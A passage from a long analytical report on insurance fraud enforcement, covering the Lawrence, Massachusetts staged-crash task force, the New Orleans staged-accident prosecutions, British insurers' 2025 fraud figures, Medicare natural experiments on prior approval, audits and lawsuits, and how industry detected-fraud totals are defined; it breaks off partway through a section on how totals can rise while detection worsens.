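On 4 September 2003, Altagracia Arias, a 65-year-old woman, died in a staged crash in Lawrence, Massachusetts, which Insurance Journal describes as the state's car insurance fraud capital at the time. By October, city police, county prosecutors and the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts had formed a task force to look for other staged accidents. It had two of the bureau's senior investigators, two detectives and its own prosecutors, and it advertised rewards on billboards.

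*The Community Insurance Fraud Initiative (CIFI)*, a five-year review by the Automobile Insurers Bureau of Massachusetts and the Insurance Fraud Bureau of Massachusetts, reports that 369 people were charged in Lawrence. The task force found that local chiropractors had employed "runners" to bring them patients from staged crashes. Before the crackdown, 22 chiropractors and physical therapists in the city had billed insurers unusually large amounts. Five years later, only four remained, and the group's total billing had fallen by 90%.

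The two bureaus also found that Lawrence once had 141 injuries per 100 accidents, compared with 38 statewide. They considered crowded staged accidents the only plausible cause.

In April 2004 the fraud bureau's director told Insurance Journal (2004) that accidents recorded by the police had fallen by nearly 40%. Police figures in Claims Journal (2004) show that ambulance runs to accidents fell by 67% over the first five months, from 922 to 303. According to an Associated Press report in Claims Journal (2005), injury claims for the first nine months of 2004 were about 70% lower than a year earlier.

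Injuries should fall faster than accidents if the missing crashes were mostly crowded fakes. But the figures don't fit together perfectly. For every 100 accidents before the crackdown, there had been about 141 injury claims. A 40% fall in accidents and a 70% fall in claims would leave 60 accidents and 42 claims. The 40 missing accidents would then account for 99 claims, or about 2.5 each, whereas the authorities said that a fake two-car collision typically produced eight. At that rate, 12 fake collisions would explain all the missing claims, and the other 28 missing accidents would need another explanation. Many staged crashes may have been smaller than the typical one, or people may have stopped reporting minor accidents when the police began to look at them more closely. (This is only rough arithmetic, because the police and the insurers counted different things over different periods.)

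### Whether the task force caused the fall

The published figures include no comparison town chosen in advance. The closest substitutes are Lawrence's neighbours, the rest of the state, and the areas that never had a task force. The first two rows of the table come from the Associated Press report and compare the first nine months of 2003 and 2004. The premiums come from Claims Journal (2007). The last two rows come from CLM, an association of claims professionals, which summarized the bureaus' ten-year review.

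| Measure | With a task force | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Injury claims under $2,000 | Lawrence: down 68% | Four neighbouring towns: double-digit falls |
| Insured car theft claims | Lawrence: down 59% | Methuen: down 51%; Andover: down 61% |
| Average premium in April 2007 | Lawrence: down 24% | Whole state: down nearly 12% |
| Lawyers' involvement in no-fault injury claims | Task-force areas: down 4% | Whole state: down 6% |
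| Average yearly saving per policyholder | Task-force areas: $185 | Other areas: $139 |

The neighbouring towns may not show what would have happened in Lawrence without a task force. Lawrence's police chief said that the same people had been staging accidents in Methuen and Haverhill. If he was right, the arrests reduced fraud there too, and a comparison with those towns can't establish that part of the fall in Lawrence had some other cause.

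A more distant town with a similar problem would have been a better control. Holyoke, on the other side of the state, had 100 injury claims per 100 accidents in 2002. But by April 2004 it had its own task force and billboards, which left only about six months for a clean comparison.

Another reason for doubt is that the statewide injury rate may already have been falling before the task force could have had much effect. It was 43 per 100 accidents in 2002, 38 in 2003 and 26 in 2008. The two bureaus take partial credit for the fall after 2003, since the programme had expanded to 12 more communities by 2006. But they had chosen those communities for their high injury rates in 2003. In the smaller ones, a few bad months may have pushed up that year's rate, which would then have fallen even without the programme.

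The savings have the same problem. If areas without a task force show what would have happened without the programme, it saved each policyholder $46 a year, a quarter of the $185. The bureaus argue that the programme's publicity also deterred fraud elsewhere, which would make the true figure higher. They concede that they can't attribute the lower premiums directly to the programme.

Everyone who produced these figures had a stake in the result. Insurers fund the fraud bureau, and its director, Daniel Johnston, was also president of the Automobile Insurers Bureau, which supplied the claims data. The police who counted the accidents and ambulance runs belonged to the task force. *A tale of the convergence of data and fraud fighting* (2009), the fraud bureau's slides for a meeting of the Casualty Actuarial Society, sums up the first task force as "And it works!!!". These interests don't make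 the numbers false, and the count of ambulance runs would be hard to manipulate, but the bureaus chose which measures to publish.

The task force probably caused much of the sudden fall in Lawrence. The fall began within months of the first arrests, was far larger than the statewide change, and coincided with the closure of clinics that had supplied the fraudulent bills. The case that the programme had a statewide effect is much weaker.

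### Whether the fraud moved elsewhere

After the crackdown in Lawrence, claims fell in all four neighbouring towns, and so did the statewide injury rate. This is fairly good evidence that the rings didn't just move to nearby towns. There is also no sign that they switched to false theft reports, since theft claims in Lawrence more than halved, though that fall could also mean that something unrelated to staged accidents was reducing claims across the area. These figures can't rule out a move across the nearby border to New Hampshire or to another kind of insurance.

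The rings could also have adapted without moving. A ring that put two people in each car instead of four would lower the injury rate while staging just as many crashes. That can't explain the results in Lawrence, where accidents fell too. For the other communities, the bureaus published the injury rate, the billing of high-volume clinics and estimates of the money saved. The billing figure would also fall if a ring spread its patients among smaller clinics. The estimated savings are harder to explain this way, but about half of the $514 million saved statewide came from places without a task force.

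The improvement seems to have lasted. The Essex District Attorney's Office reported in *DA and Fraud Bureau Partnership Drives Down Costs* (2020) that injury claims in Lawrence had remained stable since the initial fall. In nearby Lynn, they had dropped from nearly 70 per 100 in 2003 to 35 in 2018. The fraud hadn't ended, as the office was still bringing about 33 people a year to court for car insurance fraud. These results may depend on continued enforcement.

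### How the New Orleans ring tried to avoid detection

The New Orleans prosecutions provide much more detail about methods. According to Keating's indictment, he represented about 77 people from 31 staged crashes, and about 17 of the crashes led to settlements worth about $1.5 million. Kingston reports in *Pair indicted in slaying of Louisiana staged-accident suspect who was cooperating* that Keating pleaded guilty.

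The indictment alleges that Keating talked to his slammer, Damian Labeaud, about changing the locations of the crashes, varying the number of passengers, and avoiding the police and cameras. This is direct evidence that a ring at least planned to adapt. But the five crashes the indictment describes in detail, all from 2017, were very similar.

| Date | Time | Place | Passengers who posed as victims |
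|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 1:05 p.m. | Chef Menteur Highway, near Downman Road | 4 |
| 17 May | 1:28 p.m. | Calliope Street | 3 |
| 17 May | 2:00 p.m. | Chickasaw Street | 4 |
| 6 June | 12:30 p.m. | Chef Menteur Highway, near Downman Road | 4 |
| 12 June | 11:30 a.m. | Chef Menteur Highway, at the Danziger Bridge | 3 |

Three of the crashes happened on the same highway, two of them near the same junction. In four of the five, the passengers came from around Houma and Gibson, southwest of New Orleans. Each time, the slammer left and a passenger moved into the driver's seat. The indictment gives no date for Keating's advice, so the changes may have come after these crashes, or Labeaud may have ignored the advice. Either way, the advice alone doesn't show that the ring became harder to catch.

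In *Twenty-Eight Now Charged In Federal Probe into the Staging of Automobile Accidents*, the U.S. Attorney's Office alleges that another slammer, Cornelius Garrison, staged more than 50 crashes by striking lorries in their blind spots as they changed lanes. Most were on a motorway, usually at night to avoid witnesses. An accomplice told him how many passengers to use, and to crash where the city police had jurisdiction rather than in areas that the state police patrolled. This is a small, deliberate form of displacement, because the ring chose which police force to deal with. It isn't clear whether Garrison had previously worked in other areas or at other times, so these may have been his methods from the start.

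The clearest adaptation came after the crashes. According to the indictment, in June 2019 Keating told a client from one of the May crashes to drop his lawsuit because the client was connected to a passenger in the 6 June crash, which had already been flagged as fraudulent. Keating gave up one claim so that investigators would be less likely to connect it with another. An insurer that used links between claims would have lost one of those links, although the fraud had already taken place.

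Some members of the ring later targeted witnesses. The jury that convicted Motta of fraud also convicted her over an effort to pay a witness to move to the Bahamas. *Nine Charged in Staged Automobile Collision Scheme* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports that Garrison was cooperating with the FBI when he was shot dead in September 2020, and that one man has pleaded guilty to a role in his death. The office's *Jury convicts Sean Alfortish for role in staged collision scheme* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a jury convicted Alfortish of offering Garrison $500,000 to take the blame, but couldn't reach a verdict on the charges that he and another man had been involved in the killing. The laboratory simulations have no equivalent of this kind of evasion.

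### What exposed the ring

The most damaging evidence against the ring came from records it didn't control. *This scam costs La. drivers millions every year* (Perlstein, 2019) reports that a camera on the lorry exposed the staged crash of 12 June almost immediately. The three claimants dropped their lawsuit after the haulage company's lawyer revealed the video, and Keating withdrew from the case. The lawyer estimated the cameras had saved $150,000 to $250,000.

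That lawyer shared his information with the firm defending the case over the 6 June crash. In police body-camera video from the scene, a supposedly independent witness brought the officer a bottle of water and blamed the lorry driver. A voice expert concluded that the witness was Labeaud. A photograph taken a few hours later showed him leaning into the pickup truck he had visited the scene in. Phone records showed he had been in contact with the passengers and Keating before the collision. The passengers said under oath that they had got his number from men they'd seen smoking marijuana in another car.

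Defence lawyers then compared names across more than 20 other suspicious lawsuits. *'Operation Sideswipe'*, the National Insurance Crime Bureau's online preview of the 2026 trial, says that federal judges had also noticed eight nearly identical cases. Each crash could pass for an ordinary accident, as the one on 6 June did with the officer at the scene, and the pattern appeared only when someone compared the files.

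This supports the view of Óskarsdóttir and colleagues, and of Liang and colleagues at Alibaba, that links between claims are hard for organised fraudsters to hide. It doesn't test their models, because none of these accounts mentions a fraud score. The links in New Orleans also became visible only after the ring had operated for years. Prosecutors date the scheme from 2011 but indicted Labeaud only in 2019.

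Insurers may have paid some of the ring's claims despite suspecting fraud. The head of Louisiana's trucking association told Transport Topics that many insurers settled suspicious cases because they didn't want to face a local jury. A fraudster whose claim is paid for this reason learns that his method works, even though it didn't fool the insurer. Better detection alone would have done little about those cases, because insurers needed evidence strong enough to use in court. The cameras and phone records eventually provided it.

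### Why court cases can't show how often fraudsters adapt

Prosecutors can seize messages, trace payments and question accomplices, so they can establish that a particular group changed its methods, and sometimes why. An insurer's statistics rarely show this. However, an indictment is one side's version, and a cooperating defendant may have reasons to blame others. Guilty pleas and verdicts are stronger evidence. For example, Labeaud admitted driving in both of the June crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Orleans Man Pleads Guilty*.

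But these cases can't show how common adaptation is. Only rings that investigators caught come to court, and the ones that adapted best may be missing. Prosecutors are also more likely to pursue a large ring led by lawyers than a couple who faked a single collision. Suppose a state has 100 rings, 20 of which change their methods when an insurer becomes suspicious, and investigators catch 10. A researcher relying on the court files would estimate that 80% of rings adapt if 8 of the 10 were among those 20, and 0% if none were.

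The number of people charged doesn't solve this problem, because nobody knows how many staged crashes took place or how many rings stayed with one method until they stopped.

### Two British insurers' accounts of 2025

British insurers have many more claims but publish little of the data needed to measure adaptation. Aviva saw fraudsters moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims. It detected 39% more motor fraud by value in 2025, excluding the Direct Line brands it had just acquired. Allianz UK reports 84% more staged accidents and 61% more contrived ones than in 2024.

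Both accounts could be true even if fraudsters behaved the same way towards both companies. Aviva describes a change in the mix of fraud, while Allianz reports the growth of particular types. If an insurer detects 100 staged accidents and 1,000 exaggerated claims one year, then 184 and 2,500 the next, staged accidents have risen by 84% but their share of the total has fallen from 9% to 7%. Allianz also saw exaggeration increase. In one case, a claimant added injuries to an accepted £8,000 claim until it reached £56,000.

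The companies may also have caught different shares of the fraud they faced. If Allianz had detected 38% of staged accidents in 2024 and 70% in 2025, its count would have risen by 84% with no change in the number of attempts. According to the Allianz UK half-year results, the company expanded a partnership with a data company to prevent injury fraud in the first half of 2025, and the value of the fraud it detected was 34% higher than a year before. For the full year, the increase was 10.5%. If both figures count the same things, the value of detected fraud in the second half was about 8% lower than in the second half of 2024. With changes this large between half-years, it is risky to infer a trend from one year's percentages.

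Aviva stopped more than 105,000 fraudulent applications in 2025. Some of those applicants might otherwise have staged collisions, so blocking them could have reduced Aviva's staged claims even if no one switched to exaggeration. Rings that found it hard to buy cover from Aviva could also have moved to Allianz, which would fit both accounts, but neither company offers evidence that this happened.

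Neither gives the number of staged accidents behind its statement. An 84% rise could be from 25 to 46 or from 500 to 920, and the smaller change might come from a single ring. To show that fraudsters had adapted, Aviva would need to publish monthly counts of staged and exaggerated claims over several years, using the same definitions throughout, along with the number of claims it investigated. It would also need to say when its detection of staged collisions improved and show that the decline came afterwards. The most persuasive evidence would be that people, garages or hire companies linked to earlier staged collisions were now appearing in exaggerated claims.

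Allianz would need to separate a rise in attempts from an improvement in detection. It could run its 2025 detection system on the 2024 claims and count the staged accidents that were missed at the time. If the rise disappeared after this recount, better detection had caused it. If it remained, Allianz could check whether the new crashes avoided features that its older system flagged. The two companies could also compare names, phone numbers and vehicles to find rings that had moved from one to the other.

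*Insurance fraud is rising*, an article from the British consumer organisation Which?, reports that Allianz has noticed some people whose claims it declined trying again with a slightly different version. This comes closer to direct evidence of adaptation, because the insurer knows what it refused, who made the claim and what changed. Allianz could count these second attempts and check whether they leave out the detail that caused the refusal. Some will come from honest people correcting a mistake, so investigators would still have to examine a sample. The count would also miss anyone who took the revised claim to another insurer.

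## Natural experiments in Medicare on audits, lawsuits and prior approval

Neither Aviva nor Allianz can say how much fraud it would have faced with weaker detection, and the task force in Lawrence had no comparison town chosen in advance. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and for disabled people, allows much better comparisons because the government has tightened enforcement at different times in different places. Researchers can compare hospitals, doctors and ambulance companies that faced a new rule, audit or lawsuit with similar ones that didn't.

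### Comparing places before and after a change

Suppose monthly payments for a service fall from $100,000 to $40,000 in a state that introduces a new check, and from $100,000 to $90,000 in states without it. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full $60,000 fall to the check. The difference-in-differences method subtracts the $10,000 that would probably have disappeared anyway, which leaves $50,000.

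The method assumes only that payments in the two groups of states would have moved in parallel without the new check, even if the groups started with different amounts of fraud. Researchers can't observe this directly, but they can see whether payments moved in parallel beforehand. If a second group of states adopts the check a year later and payments fall there too, coincidence becomes a less likely explanation, because something else would have to lower payments in each group just as it adopted the check.

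Officials rarely choose places at random, though. They usually start where billing looks worst, and billing there might have fallen anyway. The same problem applies to the Massachusetts towns, which were chosen for their high injury rates.

### Ambulance rides to dialysis

*Ambulance Taxis* (Eliason, League and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of enforcement methods. It studies patients with kidney failure who need their blood cleaned by dialysis, typically three times a week. Medicare pays for an ambulance only when the patient can't travel safely any other way, for example because she is bedridden. Many ambulance companies ignored this rule and served as expensive taxis for patients who could have travelled safely without them. Prosecutors alleged that some companies paid patients to ride.

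Between 2003 and 2017, Medicare spent $7.7 billion on 37.5 million non-emergency rides to and from dialysis. Some of these rides were legitimate, but the number of rides more than tripled between 2003 and 2014, while the number of patients with kidney failure rose by only 54%.

In December 2014, Medicare began to require prior approval for repeated ambulance rides in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and South Carolina. Companies had to show that a patient needed an ambulance before Medicare would pay. The rule reached five more states and Washington, DC, in January 2016, and the rest of the country by August 2022. Eliason and colleagues also found 69 lawsuits over such rides, 43 criminal and 26 civil, in 26 of the 94 federal court districts. For each kind of enforcement, they compared affected districts with others over the two years before and after it began.

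| Change in the district | Medicare payments for rides | Number of rides |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Down 68% | Down about 60% |
| First criminal case | Down 19% | Down 24% |
| First civil suit | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

(The paper's summary gives 68% for rides as well as payments, but its regression results imply about 60% for rides.)

Payments fell by about 70% in the first group of states and 66% in the second. The first group had unusually high ridership, so part of its fall could have been a return to normal. The second group had started out much like the comparison states, so a return to normal probably doesn't explain the overall result.

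The difference between criminal and civil cases is less certain. For payments, the criminal estimate is only weakly significant, and the civil estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 23%. The contrast is clearer for rides, where the civil estimate rules out a fall of more than about 10%.

After a criminal indictment, Medicare payments to the accused companies fell almost to zero, but this was only 15% of the fall in spending across the district. The other 85% came from companies that prosecutors had not charged, which is a rare direct estimate of deterrence. The deterrence seems to have depended on a visible local case. Districts whose prosecutors spent more hours in court didn't have noticeably fewer rides, and further cases in the same district had little additional effect.

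Eliason and colleagues found no evidence that the drop in ambulance rides made patients miss dialysis, and could rule out even a 0.6% fall in sessions. The result was similar for patients who had taken at least 100 ambulance rides before the reform. Hospital stays and deaths didn't detectably rise either, but the estimates for deaths are much less precise. For the frequent riders, those estimates are compatible with a rise of about a quarter in monthly mortality. The patient analysis also covers only the first year.

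### Why prior approval worked better than lawsuits

Eliason and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. A company commits fraud if

*G* > *P*crim *F*crim + *P*civ *F*civ,

where *G* is the gain from fraud, each *P* is the perceived probability of a criminal or civil case, and each *F* is the penalty.

Companies that committed fraud were unlikely to be prosecuted or sued. About 1,150 companies may have provided fraudulent rides between 2007 and 2014. In that period, prosecutors brought criminal cases against 28 companies (2.4% of the estimated total), and 44 (3.8%) faced civil suits. A civil court can order a company to repay three times what it took, but the government can't collect money that the company has already spent. In 27 cases with known recoveries, the government had collected about half of what it was owed.

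The average company that faced a lawsuit had received about $5.4 million from Medicare. Eliason and colleagues estimated the expected financial penalty at about $72,000, given the low chance of a lawsuit. Leaving prison aside, fraud was therefore profitable at any margin above 1.4%. An owner can't avoid prison by emptying the company's bank account, which probably explains why criminal cases had more effect than civil ones.

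Prior approval instead reduces *G*, because the company never receives the money. Medicare refused 65% of requests in 2015 and 44% over the next three years, and the number of companies offering the rides fell by about a quarter. Spending in the pilot states fell by more than $300 million in the first two years. Medicare's chief actuary estimated that running the rule nationwide would cost only $38 million in the first year and $29 million a year after that.

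Eliason and colleagues calculate that Medicare would have saved $4.8 billion if it had required prior approval from 2003. The estimate applies an effect measured over two years to fifteen years of billing. If companies had gradually learned to get ineligible patients approved, the saving would have been smaller.

### Audits of hospital admissions

Medicare pays hospitals a largely fixed price for each admission, however long the patient stays. This makes short stays very profitable, and officials suspected that many were unnecessary. In 2011, Medicare allowed four private audit firms, each covering one region of the country, to challenge such admissions and reclaim the payments.

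A firm's software flagged suspicious claims, and a nurse or billing specialist then usually read the patient's file. In 2011, 57% of these manual reviews found no error, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% found that it had paid too little. The firms kept 9% to 12.5% of the money they corrected.

Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, measured how hospitals responded by comparing those within 100 miles of a border between two audit regions with their neighbours on the other side. In 2011, for example, auditors examined 1.4% of admissions at one Oklahoma hospital and an average of 5.4% at its neighbours in Kansas. Auditors targeted hospitals with suspicious claims, so simply comparing heavily and lightly audited hospitals would mix the effect of the audits with the reasons for them. Shi also predicted each hospital's audit rate from the rate at other hospitals in its state, so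 that its own record didn't determine the result.

When auditors examined one more percentage point of a hospital's admissions in 2011, the hospital admitted about 1.9% fewer Medicare patients the following year. Stays of two days or less fell by 4.6%, while longer stays changed little. Total admissions fell by an average of 1.5% over 2011 to 2015, but this was not statistically significant, so the long-run effect is less certain than the yearly effects.

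The table shows what that extra percentage point meant in money by 2015, for one hospital.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Payments that Medicare reclaimed and kept | $232,000 |
| Payments avoided through fewer admissions | About $1.85 million |
| Auditors' fees | $88,000 |
| Hospital's compliance costs | $455,000 |

Deterred admissions therefore made up 89% of the savings, and Medicare saved about $24 for every dollar it paid the auditors. These figures assume that Medicare returned 68% of the reclaimed money to hospitals, as part of a settlement it offered in 2014 to clear a backlog of appeals. If Medicare had kept all the reclaimed money, the deterred share would have been 72% and it would have saved $29 per dollar.

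For every $1,000 that Medicare saved, hospitals spent between $178 and $218 on compliance, depending on the same assumption. *The Costs and Benefits of Monitoring Providers* (Shi, 2021), an earlier draft, gave a single figure of $216. Most of the cost came in a one-off rise in 2011. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install software that checks whether an admission meets the insurer's rules, and such purchases probably explain much of the rise.

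Medicare's own assessments of the programme had counted only the recovered payments, which left out most of its value. The auditors' contracts paid the firms nothing for deterring admissions, and the firms lost future business when hospitals improved. Dionne and colleagues saw the same flaw in running an investigation unit as a profit centre.

To find out whether the audits harmed patients, Shi used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. Auditors could no longer challenge an admission as unnecessary if the patient's time in hospital crossed two midnights. A patient who reached the emergency department at 1 a.m. was less likely to stay past two midnights than one who came at 11 p.m., so the later patient's admission was more likely to be audited.

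In Florida, the rule made patients who arrived after midnight 0.7 percentage points less likely to be admitted than those who arrived before. The drop was as large as 5 points, or 25%, for patients of medium severity. Neither group returned to hospital more often within 30 days. Return visits are a limited measure of health because they miss deaths at home and later harm.

### Lawsuits against hospitals

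Lawsuits seem to have more effect on hospitals than on ambulance companies. In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) studied suits that accused hospitals of admitting too many patients from their emergency departments. Using all Medicare claims from 2005 to 2019, they compared hospitals that the lawsuits reached at different times. The suits reduced admission rates by 3.6 percentage points without raising mortality, and saved Medicare an estimated $1.3 billion over five years.

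In one such case, the US Department of Justice alleged that Community Health Systems, a hospital chain, had deliberately increased admissions at 119 hospitals. The chain agreed to pay $89.15 million to settle.

Two other studies found large effects on major providers. Leder-Luis's *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* examined suits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. Settlements worth $1.9 billion deterred nearly $19 billion in further spending. Leder-Luis chose successful lawsuits as case studies, so an average suit probably deters less. Howard and McCarthy's *Deterrence Effects of Antifraud and Abuse Enforcement in Health Care* (2020) found that a federal investigation into unnecessary heart defibrillators had a large and lasting effect on doctors' behaviour. The estimated deterrence was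 again about ten times the settlements.

*The Economics of Healthcare Fraud* (Leder-Luis and Malani, 2025), a review of this research, concludes that civil suits can deter large providers but are largely ineffective against small firms. A hospital has a reputation to protect and assets that a court can seize, while a small ambulance company can close and its owner may have little left to lose. Checks before payment work better than lawsuits where many small firms commit the fraud.

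More spending on enforcement doesn't always change behaviour. *Should We Do More To Police Medicaid Fraud?* (2019) examines state fraud units in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Investigations, convictions and recoveries rose substantially when states gave these units more money. Hospitals' treatment of conditions prone to fraud didn't change much, however, so counting only convictions would have made the extra spending look more successful than it was.

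### Choosing audits for their effect on other doctors

Fraud scores normally direct auditors to the providers most likely to be billing improperly. *Audit Policies Under the Sentinel Effect* (Bouayad, Padmanabhan and Chari, 2019) proposes an algorithm that also takes into account who will hear about the audit. The "sentinel effect" is the change in behaviour among doctors who learn of an audit without facing one themselves.

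The algorithm has three steps, according to FIU, Bouayad's university in Florida. It first removes doctors with a low probability of fraud. For each remaining doctor, it estimates how much an audit would deter fraud through the doctor's professional network. It then selects the doctors whose audits should deter the most.

Suppose Dr Adams has a 60% chance of billing improperly and Dr Brown has a 40% chance, but Dr Adams has two close colleagues and Dr Brown has 20. An audit recovers $10,000 if it finds improper billing, and each close colleague hears about it and reduces excess billing by $500. Auditing Dr Adams is worth $6,000 in expected recoveries and $1,000 in deterrence. Auditing Dr Brown is worth $4,000 in expected recoveries and $10,000 in deterrence, so the auditors should choose Dr Brown despite the lower fraud score. If the algorithm ignored fraud scores, it might send them to an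 honest doctor just because she has many colleagues.

Bouayad and colleagues drew on interviews, a survey of doctors and the structure of medical networks in two Florida counties, and report that the method could significantly reduce excess costs. According to FIU (2019), researchers had so far evaluated it only in health care.

Uncharged ambulance companies accounted for 85% of the criminal-case effect, which supports the basic idea, though an indictment is much more frightening than an audit. A bigger problem is that colleagues can also pass on methods of fraud. Eliason and colleagues cite earlier research finding that home health care fraud spread faster in cities where firms shared more patients. A doctor who hears about an audit might bill more honestly, or might learn which claims attract attention and disguise them. If disguising claims were common, the algorithm's estimates would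 be too optimistic.

### Whether providers found new ways to bill

Eliason and colleagues and Shi checked for several obvious ways round the rules.

| Enforcement | Period studied after the change | Possible response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior approval for ambulances | 2 years | Bill routine rides as emergencies | No change in emergency rides |
| Hospital audits | About 5 years | Add diagnoses to raise the price of each admission | Hospitals recorded fewer diagnoses |
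| Two-midnight rule | About 2 years | Record false arrival times | No cluster of arrivals just before midnight |
| Two-midnight rule | About 2 years | Keep patients longer to cross a second midnight | No rise in charges or procedures |
| Two-midnight rule | About 2 years | Keep patients "under observation" instead of admitting them | Rose by as much as admissions fell |

The last response, placing patients under observation instead of admitting them, was a real change in billing. A patient under observation may spend the same night in the same hospital, but the hospital bills for outpatient care, for which Medicare generally pays less. The government often argues that observation is the correct category, so the switch is compliance rather than evasion. But a deterred admission can still produce an outpatient bill, so any estimate that counts only the lost inpatient payments will overstate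 Medicare's saving.

The ambulance data are harder to interpret. Medicare approved 35% of requests in the first year and between 57% and 66% in later years. Companies may have stopped applying for healthy patients, or they may have learned what to write on the form. The first explanation fits better, because the number of rides stayed low. If companies had learned to get many ineligible patients approved, rides should have started to recover. The remaining riders were also sicker, and the typical patient used ambulances for three months instead of six.

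Not every company left, and in the first three states the number that provided only non-emergency rides to their dialysis patients rose from 93 to 120. Eliason told the University of Utah that companies may find it worth learning how to obtain approval only if they can spread the cost over many patients. These specialized companies would also be best placed to find weaknesses in the approval process later.

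None of these checks would detect fraudsters moving to an unrelated scheme. The owner of a closed ambulance company could start billing Medicare for wheelchairs, and Eliason and colleagues acknowledge that fraudsters may switch to schemes that are harder to detect. The 68% fall therefore applies to only one type of payment, and total fraud may have fallen by less. Measuring the difference would require following owners and managers into their next businesses.

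Two years may also be too short to see adaptation. Hospitals took about that long to respond fully to the audits, and inventing a new way round a rule could easily take longer. Shi's hospital data cover five years, so the lack of a rebound is more informative. Admissions were still low in 2015, even though Medicare had sharply reduced the audits in 2014. Hospitals may have kept using their new software, but they may also have stayed cautious because auditors could look back three years once the programme resumed.

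### Unnecessary care and deliberate fraud

The Medicare studies cover several kinds of conduct, only some of which involve an intent to deceive. Leder-Luis and Malani define health care fraud as any mismatch among the care the insurer considers appropriate, the care the provider gives and the care the provider bills for. One form is upcoding, as when a hospital treats simple pneumonia but bills for a severe case. Another is giving and billing for treatment that the patient doesn't qualify for, which includes both the ambulance rides and the disputed admissions.

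The ambulance cases look more deliberate. Companies needed paperwork showing that their passengers couldn't travel any other way, and in some prosecutions the evidence included video of supposedly bedridden patients walking. By contrast, a doctor has to decide whether to admit a patient with chest pain before knowing how the illness will develop. The American Hospital Association (2016) argued in a court brief that no clear clinical standards exist for choosing between admission and observation.

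Some hospitals may still have exploited that uncertainty on purpose. Penn LDI's *For-profit hospitals admit at higher rates from emergency departments than nonprofits* describes allegations that chains pressured or fired doctors who missed admission targets. It also notes that a hospital may settle a lawsuit without being guilty. Shi thinks hospitals made some of the unnecessary admissions unknowingly, because admissions fell over two years, whereas in other studies spending dropped almost at once after action against fraud.

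Stopping care that breaks the rules can make patients worse off. Leder-Luis and Malani discuss for-profit hospices that the government sued for enrolling patients who weren't dying. Later research suggested that these enrolments saved Medicare money, because hospice care replaced more expensive treatment, and improved patients' quality of life.

The distinction affects how well the results apply to insurance fraud. A hospital that makes careless admissions can respond to audits by buying software and following the rules, and stay in business. A ring that stages collisions has no honest business to keep, so it must stop, move or hide better. The hospital studies therefore probably overstate how readily organised fraudsters would give up. The small ambulance companies are a closer match. In their case, civil suits had no detectable effect, but refusing to pay without proof removed most of the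 billing.

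## What detected-fraud totals and random audits reveal about missed fraud

Researchers could measure the effect of enforcement in Medicare because the government records every payment, fraudulent or not. Private insurers mostly publish the number and value of the frauds they caught. These totals leave out missed fraud, which an insurer has to estimate to tell whether its detector is getting worse.

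### Britain's totals for detected fraud

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, counted 98,400 detected frauds worth £1.16 billion in 2024, up from 88,100 worth £1.14 billion in 2023. Its latest release, from October 2026, covers 2025. According to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, the number of cases fell by 2.7% to 93,900, while their value rose by 14% to £1.34 billion.

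The ABI revises these figures, so it is easy to compare an original figure with a revised one by mistake. The ABI's *Industry Detects £1 bn in fraudulent claims amid crackdown on insurance fraud* originally gave 84,400 cases for 2023, which was later revised to 88,100. A 2.7% fall to 93,900 in 2025 implies about 96,500 cases for 2024 instead of 98,400, and Insurance News' *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb* gave 96,500 for that year. The revision to the 2023 figure (3,700 cases) was larger than the fall in 2025 (about 2,600).

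Hughes (2026), in *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, takes the higher average value, £14,300 per case, as a sign that fraudsters are going after larger sums. Higher repair costs could also raise the average. The number of motor frauds barely changed, from 51,700 to 51,900, but their value rose by about 8%. Unless the ABI also revised its 2024 motor figure, roughly £100 million of the £160 million overall rise came from outside motor, property and travel insurance. Fewer than 90 claims of £1.2 million each, the size of one the ABI reported for 2018, would account for that £100 million.

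The industry totals don't support Aviva's view that fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggeration. Detected cases of contrived incidents and losses rose by 30% in 2025, to about 5,600, the largest increase of any type. Insurers detected 26,900 exaggerated losses, only 5% more than the ABI first reported for 2023. But the totals don't refute Aviva's view either, because the contrived category isn't limited to car crashes and Aviva's customers may differ from other insurers' customers.

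### What counts as a detected fraud

The ABI's *Detected insurance frauds in 2018* (2019) defines detected and suspected fraud separately. For a fraud to count as detected, the insurer must be able to show that someone probably lied to gain money. The case must also have led to an outcome, such as a refused claim or a cancelled policy, and the insurer must have told the person that fraud was the reason.

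A claims handler who has a reason for suspicion, such as a high-risk flag from the insurer's software, may challenge the claimant. The claim counts as suspected fraud if the claimant then withdraws it without a credible explanation, accepts a much smaller settlement, or stops cooperating. The published totals appear to include these cases, though the Association of British Insurers (ABI) accepts that some may have an innocent explanation.

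Under these definitions, a detector can raise the total just by flagging more claims. Suppose new software flags an extra 10,000 honest claims, and 3% of the claimants drop their claims when the insurer asks for more paperwork. The insurer can then report 300 more suspected frauds, even though all 300 claims were honest.

The detected-fraud total also depends on which claims the insurer challenges. A withdrawn claim doesn't count as suspected fraud if the insurer routinely challenges every claim of that type. The ABI's *General insurance claims fraud* (2009) describes a six-month trial of a new interviewing technique on claims under £1,500, all of which the insurer had previously sent on for payment. During the trial, claimants withdrew 27% of the claims, and the insurer referred 13% to fraud investigators and significantly reduced another 9%. Under the later definition, the 27% would count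 as suspected fraud if red flags had prompted the interviews, but not if the insurer interviewed every claimant.

Andrew Twambley of Access to Justice, a group that speaks for claimants, has criticised the definition of suspected fraud as too broad. In Actuarial Post's *Comment on the report by the ABI on insurance fraud*, he asked how many of the 67,000 motor claims that the ABI had called fraudulent in an earlier year were only suspected. Publishing separate totals for suspected and proven fraud would be an easy improvement, but the ABI's figures would still exclude a large group of exaggerated injury claims that insurers paid.

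### How a total can rise while a detector gets worse

The table gives four possible explanations for the increase from 88,100 to 98,400 cases. Only the published totals are real. "Other cases counted" are honest claims that the insurer recorded as suspected fraud.

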